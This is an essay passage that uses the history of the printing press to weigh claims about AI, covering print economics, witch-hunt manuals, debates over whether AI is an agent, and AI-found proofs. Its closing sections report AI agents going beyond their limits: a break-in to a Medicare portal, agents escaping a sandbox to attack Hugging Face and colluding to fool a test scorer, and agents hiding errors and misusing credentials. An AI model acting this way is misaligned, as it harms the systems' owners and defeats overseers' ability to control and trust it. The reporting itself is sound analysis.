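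The two studies are also hard to combine. Dittmar's estimate includes the effect of religion if the press made cities Protestant and Protestantism made them rich. Rubin's includes the effect of growth if the press made cities grow and growing cities were quicker to convert. Rubin checked for this and found that distance from Mainz didn't predict sixteenth-century growth among his cities, which supports his argument but weakens Dittmar's. He recommends "extreme caution" about any claim linking either the press or the Reformation to later wealth.

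*How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017) is the study closest to the reassurance argument. It again used distance from Mainz as an instrument, and found that early printing cities became the birthplaces of a larger number of famous scientists and artists, with no significant effect on the number of political leaders. In a comparison without an instrument, countries with more radio and television sets produced a larger number of famous performers and athletes, but not of famous scientists. However, the researchers counted people with biographies in many languages of Wikipedia or in standard reference works, so print may have made scientists easier to remember rather than more common. They interpret their results in roughly this way, as a change in the historical record.

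Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. Instead of relying on Mainz, it uses the early deaths of firm owners, which presumably had nothing to do with how the city was doing. When an established printer died, the firm's output dropped, but new firms moved in and the city ended up with more competition. The study treats competition among printers as shaping the press's effect on a city, and competition depends on local conditions that could have been different.

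### Manuals for witch-hunters

People who make the alarm argument often cite the witch trials. A typical article, by a philosophy teacher in Religion News Service, describes how printing helped to create "the era's equivalent of a viral conspiracy theory", spread by the *Malleus Maleficarum* or "Hammer of Witches", a manual on sale by 1486.

In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) argue that a new theory of witchcraft had to come before large-scale witch hunts. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries, but the hunts began rather abruptly. According to Cosmos, learned authorities barely agreed on who witches were or where their powers came from, and Heinrich Kramer, the friar behind the *Malleus*, answered with complete confidence. Officials who accepted his theory saw the world differently and began to hold trials.

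To test this, Doten-Snitker and colleagues compared the publication of such manuals with the spread of trials among Central European cities. They allowed for climate, the strength of local government, religious competition and the links between cities. Each new edition of the *Malleus* was associated with an increase in trials in the city where it appeared. They conclude that the press "did not cause the inception" of the theory but "fostered its spread".

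Doten-Snitker and colleagues rely on measuring whatever else might have caused the trials, and they have no equivalent of the distance from Mainz. A printer whose neighbours were already talking about witches had good reason to reprint the *Malleus*, so existing fear may partly explain why the book was reprinted. They make a good case that print contributed to the trials, but not that it would have been enough to cause them.

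The dates support the same conclusion. The worst waves of trials came between about 1560 and 1630, generations after the first edition. By then critics were publishing too. The physician Johann Weyer attacked the trials in a book in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee did the same in 1631, after hearing the confessions of people condemned to burn.

### Why the first printers went broke

The benefits of print were also slow to arrive. In Dwarkesh's 2026 interview *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Ada Palmer attributes the delay to the lack of any way to sell mass-produced goods. A printer had to pay for the paper and labour of a whole edition before selling any copies. She says Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles in a small landlocked town, sold seven to the priests who were allowed to read them, and went bankrupt. His lender took over the press and also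 went bankrupt, and his apprentices fled to Venice to escape their debts.

Travellers changed ships in Venice, so a printer there could give ten Bibles to each of thirty captains bound for thirty cities. Later, printers traded at book fairs, arriving with a thousand copies of one title and going home with five copies each of two hundred. Palmer thinks that printers didn't make money reliably until the 1490s, forty years after the invention, and that print went on causing upheaval for about 150 years. She compares the slow start with e-books, which existed in some form by the 1970s but had no real market until Amazon brought out the Kindle.

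Seven can't be the number of Bibles Gutenberg sold. In March 1455 the future Pope Pius II wrote that he had heard every copy of Gutenberg's Bible had a buyer before the printing was finished. Johann Fust, the lender who sued Gutenberg that year, later ran a successful printing firm with Gutenberg's former assistant, Peter Schöffer. Palmer simplifies a complicated history into a good story, as do people who say that Gutenberg freed the medieval mind.

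Her main point doesn't depend on Gutenberg's accounts, though. Pettegree notes in *Print and the Reformation* that the scholars who first welcomed print knew they wanted more and cheaper books for themselves, but had much less idea how anyone could make money from it. Printing was also a financial risk. According to Dittmar, a full set of equipment cost a craftsman four to ten years' wages, and some early printers moved from town to town looking for a backer. So people who lived through the first decades of print got relatively few of the benefits that speakers now credit to it. This makes the printing press a poor example for anyone who expects AI to help quickly.

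### Three popular stories

Sonja Drimmer is annoyed by the slogan that the printing press "democratized knowledge", and she criticizes it almost word by word. If "printing" means pressing marks onto a surface, people were already doing that with carved seals in ancient Mesopotamia. If it means Gutenberg's machine, that depended on paper, roads, boats and people who could already read, since no investor in Mainz would have paid for a product without customers. "Democratized" properly means giving more people political power, which is different from letting more people buy something. She asks readers to think of violent things that damage democracy when more people own them. As for "knowledge", she points out that much of what the presses produced was rubbish.

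Palmer takes nearly the opposite view. In her 2023 essay she calls information revolutions disruptive but also democratising, and writes that "democratizing expression always aids the democratization of power". "Always" is too strong. The powerful bought printing too, as Rubin's list of the Church's print orders shows, and in Germany pamphlets helped spread a religious conflict, which ended in a war that destroyed whole cities.

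But Drimmer is a little strict about the word "democratized". Most people who use it just mean "made widely available", and that can be checked. Nearly three quarters of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin. Thomas Platter, a poor boy from the Alps who later became a printer, remembered a school in the early 1500s where nine teachers lectured in one room at once and nobody had a printed book. Literacy did rise a great deal in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden, but over the following centuries. Print made texts available to many more people, but slowly, and mostly to those who lived near a press or could afford schooling.

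The second story is a warning against regulation. Supposedly, the Ottoman sultans Bayezid II and Selim I banned printing on pain of death, in 1485 and 1515, and their empire fell behind Europe as a result. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI in the United Arab Emirates, has used a version of it to argue against overregulating AI. In a 2017 article, *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz found that nobody has produced the text of either decree. She traced the claim to European writers, the earliest of whom wrote about a century after the first supposed ban. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul within a couple of decades of 1485, and in 1588 Sultan Murad III allowed European merchants to sell printed Arabic books in his empire.

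Muslims in Istanbul did not set up a press for books in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s, a delay that needs explaining. Rubin and two colleagues have proposed that rulers restricted printing to protect the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy. Schwartz objects to the usual framing of the question because it assumes that any sensible society would have switched to print at once. Ottoman readers already had a large and well-organised trade in manuscripts. Even if lost decrees turn up, someone would still have to show that late printing made the empire fall behind, and Dittmar's results for inland cities suggest that a press alone may not have increased growth much.

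The third story is the supposed panic over Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast in October 1938. Socolow blames the newspapers for exaggerating it, and he and Jefferson Pooley set out the evidence in a 2013 article for *Slate*. A ratings company happened to telephone 5,000 households that evening. Only 2 percent said they were listening to Welles, and none described the programme as news. Most of the audience was listening to a popular comedian on another network.

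The larger figures come from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, whose 1940 book estimated that more than a million people were frightened. He relied partly on a poll taken six weeks later, after people had read about the panic, and Pooley and Socolow complain that he counted people who felt disturbed or excited as having panicked. His team also chose most of the people for its detailed interviews because the play had upset them.

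Two percent of a national audience is still a lot of people, and some of them were scared. But the 1938 broadcast is very weak evidence that a convincing fake will panic a whole country. There are better measurements of how other broadcasts have influenced people.

### What is left of reassurance and alarm

The history of printing can still support narrower claims about AI. Printing quickly copied what people had already worked out, such as merchants' arithmetic, Luther's theology and Kramer's theory of witches. The effects depended on who took up these ideas and whether they had ships, sympathetic town councils or courts.

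The reassurance argument is weakest in its premise that print did far more good than harm. Dittmar, Rubin and the others measured growth, conversions and famous births, but none of them weighed these against the wars. Cowen may be right that the press was worth having, but that is his own judgement, and no historian has measured it. The modest version of the argument holds up better, because Johns describes people noticing piracy and forgery and building institutions to deal with them, which is the kind of correction the argument requires. But correction was slow, and people often corrected the wrong thing. Palmer told Dwarkesh about inquisitors who raided an underground bookshop in eighteenth-century France, took no interest in the Voltaire and the Rousseau, and were horrified by some technical treatises on the Trinity.

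The alarm argument is right that print helped to spread persecution, but the history supports it only in a narrower form. The clearest case is a manual on whom to prosecute and why, written for officials who had courts. That is little support for the fear that easily produced frightening claims will by themselves turn a population violent, and rather more for the fear that a wrong theory, stated confidently, will reach people who already have the power to act on it.

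## Asking who composes the message

Heinrich Kramer had to come up with his theory of witches and write the *Malleus Maleficarum* before a press could copy it, and a printer had to decide that the book was worth printing. Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI can do both the writer's part and the printer's part, which would make it unlike any earlier technology.

### Harari's argument

Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, compares AI with the press and the atom bomb. People decide what a press prints and which city a bomb destroys. With AI, he says, the machine begins to make these decisions, and eventually it will also decide which new AI systems to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone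 a new holy book. AI can do both. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A press cannot write a book, and it does not choose which books to print.
2. AI systems can do both.
3. Something that composes and chooses by itself is an agent, not a tool.
4. So AI is an agent, not a tool.
5. So the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to AI.

Harari uses "agent" to mean something that makes its own decisions. Eisenstein meant much less when she called the press an agent of change, and software companies mean somewhat less by an AI agent, which only has to pursue a task over many steps.

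The argument conflates three claims: that AI composes, that it selects, and that it has aims of its own. Each can be true without the others. Eighteenth-century music lovers made minuets by throwing dice to pick ready-made bars from a table, and the result was often a new tune, even though dice have no aims. A spam filter selects messages without writing any, and a cat waiting at a closed door has an aim without composing anything.

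Most of Harari's present-day examples are about selecting, such as AI systems that decide who gets a bank loan, a job or a university place. But a bank can also turn people down by adding up points on a printed form, and nobody thinks the form is an agent. Harari could fairly reply that a person wrote the form, whereas nobody wrote the rule inside a trained model and often nobody can state it. That makes the decision harder to challenge, but it doesn't show that the model wants anything. Step 3 needs something like wanting, because otherwise the dice would come close to counting as an agent too.

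Step 5 may hold even if step 3 fails, because a comparison with print could fail for a machine that writes new text, whether or not anyone calls the machine a tool.

### Libraries, markets and models

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans defend nearly the opposite view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think it is a basic mistake to discuss large models (language models and similar models that produce images or video) as intelligent agents. They class these models as cultural technologies, which, like writing, print and libraries, let people use information that others have produced. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text, and with the workers whom the company paid to rate the model's answers.

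In their view, models are also a social technology because they summarise information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A baker who sees the price of flour rise doesn't need to know whether a harvest failed or a port closed, because the price combines the effects of such events into one number. An election result similarly summarises the opinions of millions of voters. Such summaries are useful, though they leave out nearly all the detail. Unlike a library catalogue, which only lists what exists, a model can also rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

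For Farrell and colleagues, agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it when the evidence changes, and set themselves new goals. They see the confident falsehoods that language models produce as a sign that the models have no conception of truth. They also deny that more data and computing power would turn a model into an agent. They suggest that people see agents in chatbots because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

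Shalizi is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which he wrote alone. He writes that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going wild. Telling a model to "be an agent" only gets it to produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between live intelligence and "intellect", which is intelligence that a society has stored in habits, signs and rules. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people learn but could never have invented. Shalizi thinks models give people access to a great deal of stored intellect. In a 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he called generative AI a mechanised tradition. He meant this partly as praise, since much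 of human culture is also formulaic and he sees nothing wrong with that.

Shalizi also retells a story from the early days of AI that makes it harder to say who composes anything. By January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. So Simon gathered his wife, his three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program. Each person followed the card when called on, and together they proved the theorems. Simon thought the children were no more responsible for the proofs than the slave boy whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem in Plato's *Meno*.

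### Summaries and who loses by them

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi developed the social half of the view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main term is "coarse-graining", which means a simplified summary of something too complex to handle in full. Macaques use one when they exchange signals of submission, from which they learn who would beat whom without having to remember every fight. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text.

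Farrell and Shalizi's best example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the grading rules looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with AI, and perhaps worse, since nobody can fully describe what a model leaves out.

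They do think they know what kind of thing it leaves out. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, so it will do worse on rare cases and on "anything genuinely novel", possibly with no sign that something is wrong. Daniel Berliner, a political scientist they quote, expects that an AI reading public comments on a new law for a government would group the common complaints well but miss the one letter about a problem nobody had thought of, which may be the letter most worth reading.

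None of this makes AI harmless, and the four don't claim that it does. They think it was reasonable to fear that print and television would spread misinformation, and that calling models a cultural technology makes their likely effects look larger. Editors, peer review and libel law limited the damage from print, but only because people worked hard to set them up. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, compares models, markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction who turn on their masters. A market can ruin a town without anyone intending it, and a bad summary can do great harm without a machine planning it. In the essay with Shalizi, Farrell recalls that in Maoist China provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took crops based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

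The four also accept that later systems could be agents, since human brains are physical and are agents. Farrell and colleagues deny only that large language models are agents, any more than library catalogues were. Harari calls ChatGPT and its contemporaries "extremely primitive" and talks mostly about future systems. So some of the disagreement is about timing, and both sides could be right, Farrell and colleagues about present systems and Harari about later ones.

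### Following an answer back to its source

Comparing a language model to a card catalogue is doubtful even if one is sure that models have no aims. A catalogue card directs readers to a shelf, where they find a volume with an author and a publisher, and perhaps notice a better one beside it. Qadri and colleagues contrast this with a language model, which breaks its training texts into fragments and blends the patterns in them before anyone asks a question. The answer therefore doesn't show where its claims came from. A claim from a peer-reviewed paper can read exactly like one from a chat forum, so readers lose the clues they would normally use to decide how far to trust it.

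Qadri and colleagues classify this loss as structural. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link to what they find. That restores some of what was missing, but readers still get a rewritten version of the source, and the rewriting can introduce errors.

In the town with the bad well, residents who doubt the printed notice can ask the doctor who signed it. If they doubt the chatbot's advice, they first have to find out whether it came from the doctor, a plumbing forum or a mixture of texts about other people's wells. A chatbot can also hide disagreement. If experts are split on whether filtering the water is enough, readers of an encyclopaedia with named contributors can challenge the person who wrote the entry, while a model may simply state the more common opinion in a confident tone.

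Print was never perfectly traceable, and some printers put false names on their title pages to hide the source of a text. But hiding it took some effort, whereas a reader of a model's output has to work to find any source at all.

The loss may also be less complete than "dissolves its sources" suggests. Shalizi points to influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how much each training text contributed to a particular output. Anyone with access to both the model and its training texts can use it to trace an answer back, at least roughly. For the best-known models, that access is mostly limited to the companies that built them. The blending is inherent in how the models work, but a law or company policy could change who is able to trace answers to their sources.

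This is a problem for the cultural technology view, though it doesn't refute it. Farrell and Shalizi say that a model creates a social relationship between its users and the people who wrote the training text, and that users have the illusion of dealing with a machine alone. A reader of Luther's pamphlets knew that the relationship was with Luther. The job applicant and the thousands of earlier applicants will never learn each other's names, and the applicant can't write back to them if the advice is bad.

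### A disproof in geometry

If models only rework what people have written, they should be poor at finding anything new. Gopnik has contrasted innovation with imitation for years. In the John Templeton Foundation's account of her work, innovation means discovering something new about the world, and imitation means learning from what others already know. In *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik call AI models "efficient and powerful imitation engines". They tested whether models could discover new tools and new causal structures, and compared the answers with children's. The paper's subtitle refers to what children can do that the models cannot do "yet".

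Mathematics is a good place to check, because experts can establish whether a result is correct and usually whether it is new. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

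Erdős did better by picking a different distance. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four of them lie straight along the grid lines, and the other eight are 3 steps one way and 4 steps the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, giving about 6n pairs. Bigger grids allow distances that work in even more directions, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed δ above zero, the count would fall below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

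On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. This exponent is so small that n^0.014 is only about 25 even when n is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. But n^0.014 keeps growing with n, and eventually these arrangements have more pairs than any grid of Erdős's kind.

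Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). Each point of a grid can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The 12 directions in the example are then 12 numbers, and adding any of them to a grid point gives another point at the right distance. The model replaced the numbers a + bi with richer number systems, which contain many more steps of the right length.

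Mathematicians had counted steps of this kind before, but within one fixed number system. The new idea was to use an endless sequence of systems of higher and higher degree. (The degree is roughly how many ordinary numbers it takes to write down one number in the system, so two for a + bi.) The proof starts with points in a space with many dimensions, then flattens them onto the plane. Each increase in degree multiplies the number of unit pairs per point by at least some fixed factor, while the number of points grows by at most another fixed factor. So the number of pairs per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n, which Erdős thought impossible.

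Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists knew that suitable sequences of number systems existed, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published, for a different purpose, a counting argument much like the one that produces the steps.

### How new was it?

The mathematicians who checked the proof were impressed, but they disagree about what kind of achievement it was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, was a little less surprised once he saw the construction. A human would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, have faith in unusual number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory well, and few people met all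 these conditions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can stay longer "in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can.

Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had only found a counterexample. His attempt to explain his relief is more useful than most comments on AI and creativity.

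Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints contain k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits would mean about a thousand attempts. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is to look for a counterexample. This choice between proof and disproof is nominally one bit, but the hint carried more information because hardly anyone expected a disproof. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short. He thinks the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would be considerably longer, because they needed several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

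He admits to "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured either list. He would also have recommended the result to one of the best mathematics journals without hesitation. He expects AI to solve problems soon that will be harder to explain away.

In August OpenAI published ten more results, from a model called Astra, which illustrate the loss of provenance. OpenAI said in its announcement that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, one proof about packing balls into high-dimensional space depended on an uncredited argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another proof, in group theory, combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and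 at the same time elementary". OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised to update the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit and blamed its publicity department.

That same month *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still rated AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a new method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can be labelled true or false so as to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, about a million for 20 statements and a trillion for 40. Better methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially, and many computer scientists assumed this was unavoidable. The new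 method's running time grows more slowly than exponentially. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input.

OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption and supplied a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so by Gowers's measure, knowing that a faster method existed may have been a large part of the hint. Like the geometry result, the refutation overturned a common belief by constructing something. But a method that works for every problem of a certain type is harder to attribute to luck than a single counterexample.

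### What the results refute

Farrell and Shalizi's essay came out nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, and none of the four appears to have published a response to it since. Farrell had responded to earlier progress, however. The blog post *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes his August 2025 newsletter, in which he acknowledged that models had improved in the five months since the *Science* article. He kept to his position and added that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to talk less about human-level AI. IVADO's *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026) describes a March 2026 workshop where Evans gave a talk called "Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought". Judging by the title, he thinks that even a model working through a problem alone is doing something social.

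The mathematical result fits well with their *Science* article, which suggests that models, by drawing on so many texts at once, might find connections that no single person had noticed. The link between advanced number theory and dots on a page is one such connection. The model couldn't have built it without decades of papers by number theorists, most of whom had no interest in the unit distance problem. On this reading, the disproof is the best example yet of a cultural technology at work.

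Their account of novelty is much weaker. The four wrote that models are least accurate in situations that are rare in the training text or entirely new, and Shalizi wrote that they are not reasoning systems at all. But an open problem has no solution in the training text to summarise. A proof also has to be right at every step, so a typical-sounding sentence in the wrong place ruins it. Defenders could say that only the combination was new. But human mathematicians mostly combine existing ideas too, and Shalizi himself insists that human culture is full of formulas, so if recombining old material never counted as innovation, very few people would count as innovators.

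The theory may have gone wrong because it describes language models as developers first trained them, to reproduce the patterns in existing text. Developers now also reward models for solving problems correctly, which pushes the models away from what a typical writer would have written. Shalizi allowed for this in a footnote, where he called the possibilities of deliberately departing from the training text "huge", though he was thinking mainly of art.

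Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, offers another way to limit what the machines have done, arguing that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. The argument has some merit. The model's unit distance proof was valid, but the mathematicians who studied it shortened it and found that one step was more complicated than necessary. Bloom gives only a "moderated yes" when he asks whether the proof taught anyone something new about geometry. That is a good reason to keep employing mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the model merely copied, because the proof would be new even if nobody understood it.

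So Harari is right that AI can compose. The mathematics is a stronger example than the commentary on the Bible, which critics could dismiss as a mixture of older commentaries.

### Who chose the problem?

His claim about selecting is only partly right so far. OpenAI gave its model a collection of problems that Erdős had chosen, and the company writes that people "choose the problems that matter". The historian Dan Cohen similarly calls chatbots "answer-machines" for questions that people ask. However, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in some cases algorithms formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with very little help.

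When a person gives a model a problem, the model may make nearly all the choices about how to solve it. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical tests and checked one another's work. During this time Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The model produced a new partial result, and a proof of the hypothesis itself, found with AI, followed in November. A printing press can't choose which ideas to pursue or reject, as the model did here, although Sumner still chose the problem.

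None of these results, however, requires the model to have aims beyond what somebody typed in, and sometimes it needed a push to pursue even those. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompts that Anthropic's researchers used when they had Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography. In one prompt, the researchers complain that the models assume a problem is impossible "so they don't try", and in another they remind the model that the point is to find something worth publishing. The ambition seems to belong to the researchers. Mathematical results can't show whether AI systems follow aims of their own when they carry out tasks in the world.

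Someone can therefore reject the printing comparison using the first of Harari's three claims without relying on the third. That first claim matters most to the reassurance argument. Print helped science by copying what scientists had found. If AI can also make discoveries, it may do more for science than print did, but the history of print isn't evidence for that additional benefit. The modest version of the argument, in which people notice mistakes and correct them, is weaker wherever readers can't tell where a claim came from. Steven Miller could point to his own argument in a paper of nearly 250 pages because he had helped write it, but the resident with the stomach ache doesn't have that advantage.

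## Asking whether the machine acts on its own

A chatbot's wrong answer about the well harms nobody until a resident reads it and drinks the water. Nobody wrote the answer, but it resembles a misprinted notice in this way. An AI agent can do harm without a reader. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists producing research reports, buying things online and developing software among the ordinary jobs that agents do from a set of instructions. Unlike a research report, a purchase takes effect even if nobody reads what the agent produced.

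Whether a machine acts on its own is a separate question from who composes the message. A crude script that writes no text can delete a company's files. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture composed a proof, but the proof changed nothing until people read it. Harari conflates the two questions when he calls AI an agent rather than a tool.

An AI agent can take an action that no person specifically chose, and the action can take effect without anyone having to read anything first. Print and broadcasting lack this combination. Older machines can also act without a reader. A thermostat turns on the heating, and a radio signal can steer a model boat with no listener aboard. But a person decided beforehand what each signal would make the boat do. The user of an AI agent states a goal and the agent picks the steps, some of which the user may never have thought of.

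### Where somebody could refuse

Before the *Malleus Maleficarum* could hurt anyone, a printer had to accept it, booksellers had to carry it from town to town, an official had to act on it and a court had to convict. Any of these people could have refused, and a town council could have seized the books. A radio programme depends on fewer people, because once the station broadcasts it, only the listeners remain. Still, Welles's play about a Martian invasion could affect traffic only if listeners who believed it acted on that belief.

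The doctor's warning about the well can take either route:

| Stage | Printed notice | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The doctor writes the notice | The doctor gives the agent a goal |
| Preparation | The printer can refuse the job | A person can object, if the agent has to ask first |
| Release | The council can seize the sheets | A password or spending limit can block the agent |
| Effect | Each resident decides whether to boil water | The email has gone and the radio slot is paid for |
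| Afterwards | The doctor can print a correction | Someone who notices can undo the action, if it is reversible |

An approval step can do an editor's work, and a password can do some of an official's. But nobody in the right-hand column corresponds to the resident who reads the notice and wonders whether it is a hoax. The nearest equivalent is whoever runs the receiving computer, who usually decided months earlier what to let in. A password check can confirm that a sender has the password, but it can't consider whether the request makes sense, as a reader can.

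Readers were never a complete safeguard, though. Suppose a pamphlet urges people to burn down a mill, and each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying. With 1,000 readers, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

Readers who are reluctant to act on what they read give poor protection against harm that one person can do alone, but much better protection against projects that need many people to cooperate. A few unwilling clerks and jailers can slow down a witch-hunt, for example. If AI agents could do the clerks' work, that protection would be lost.

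### The Medicare break-in

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes statistics, and obtained both public and non-public files.

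The damage seems to have been slight. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the portal holds non-sensitive figures and that, as far as anyone knew, the agent had not reached personal information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

Hardly any of the possible stopping points worked, however. The institute's defences held, but the portal's failed. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models typically have, and it apparently didn't need anyone's approval to move on to a second site. The time of day doesn't explain this, since it was late morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

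It then took people a long time to find out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back over billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff there found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of the incident on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

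Governments were also slow to respond to print, but they seldom had much trouble discovering that a pamphlet existed. A pamphlet has to reach readers to have any effect, so its opponents eventually get a copy. An intrusion takes effect even if nobody notices it, and the record of this one went undetected among billions of others for nearly eight weeks.

In the other well-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. According to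 people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the break-in went on for days and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

### Nineteen cases out of how many?

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The first six disclosed under a new framework included one in which an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six arose while OpenAI was training or testing unreleased models, and the misbehaviour included hiding errors, misusing login credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial,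 medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Nineteen is only the number of cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, so dividing it by the billions of runs doesn't give the rate at which agents misbehave.

Publication habits can distort a comparison between companies even more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluator METR, includes 24 cases from public documents, most of which its compilers believe happened in real use. Twenty-one come from the reports that Anthropic issues with its new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave seven times as badly, because a company that published nothing would appear to have no incidents. When British evaluators ran their own tests,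 agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, August).

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user complaints from public posts on sites popular with programmers. The project rated the incidents in about 79 percent of them as causing either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from. In 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, users describe irreversible or critical harm. The largest category is overeagerness, which would cover the agent that bought the doctor a slot on local radio. Nobody has verified the reports, and few people post about an agent that did what they wanted.

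So these collections establish that agents do act outside their instructions, sometimes with serious results, and say very little about how often.

### How often agents cheat

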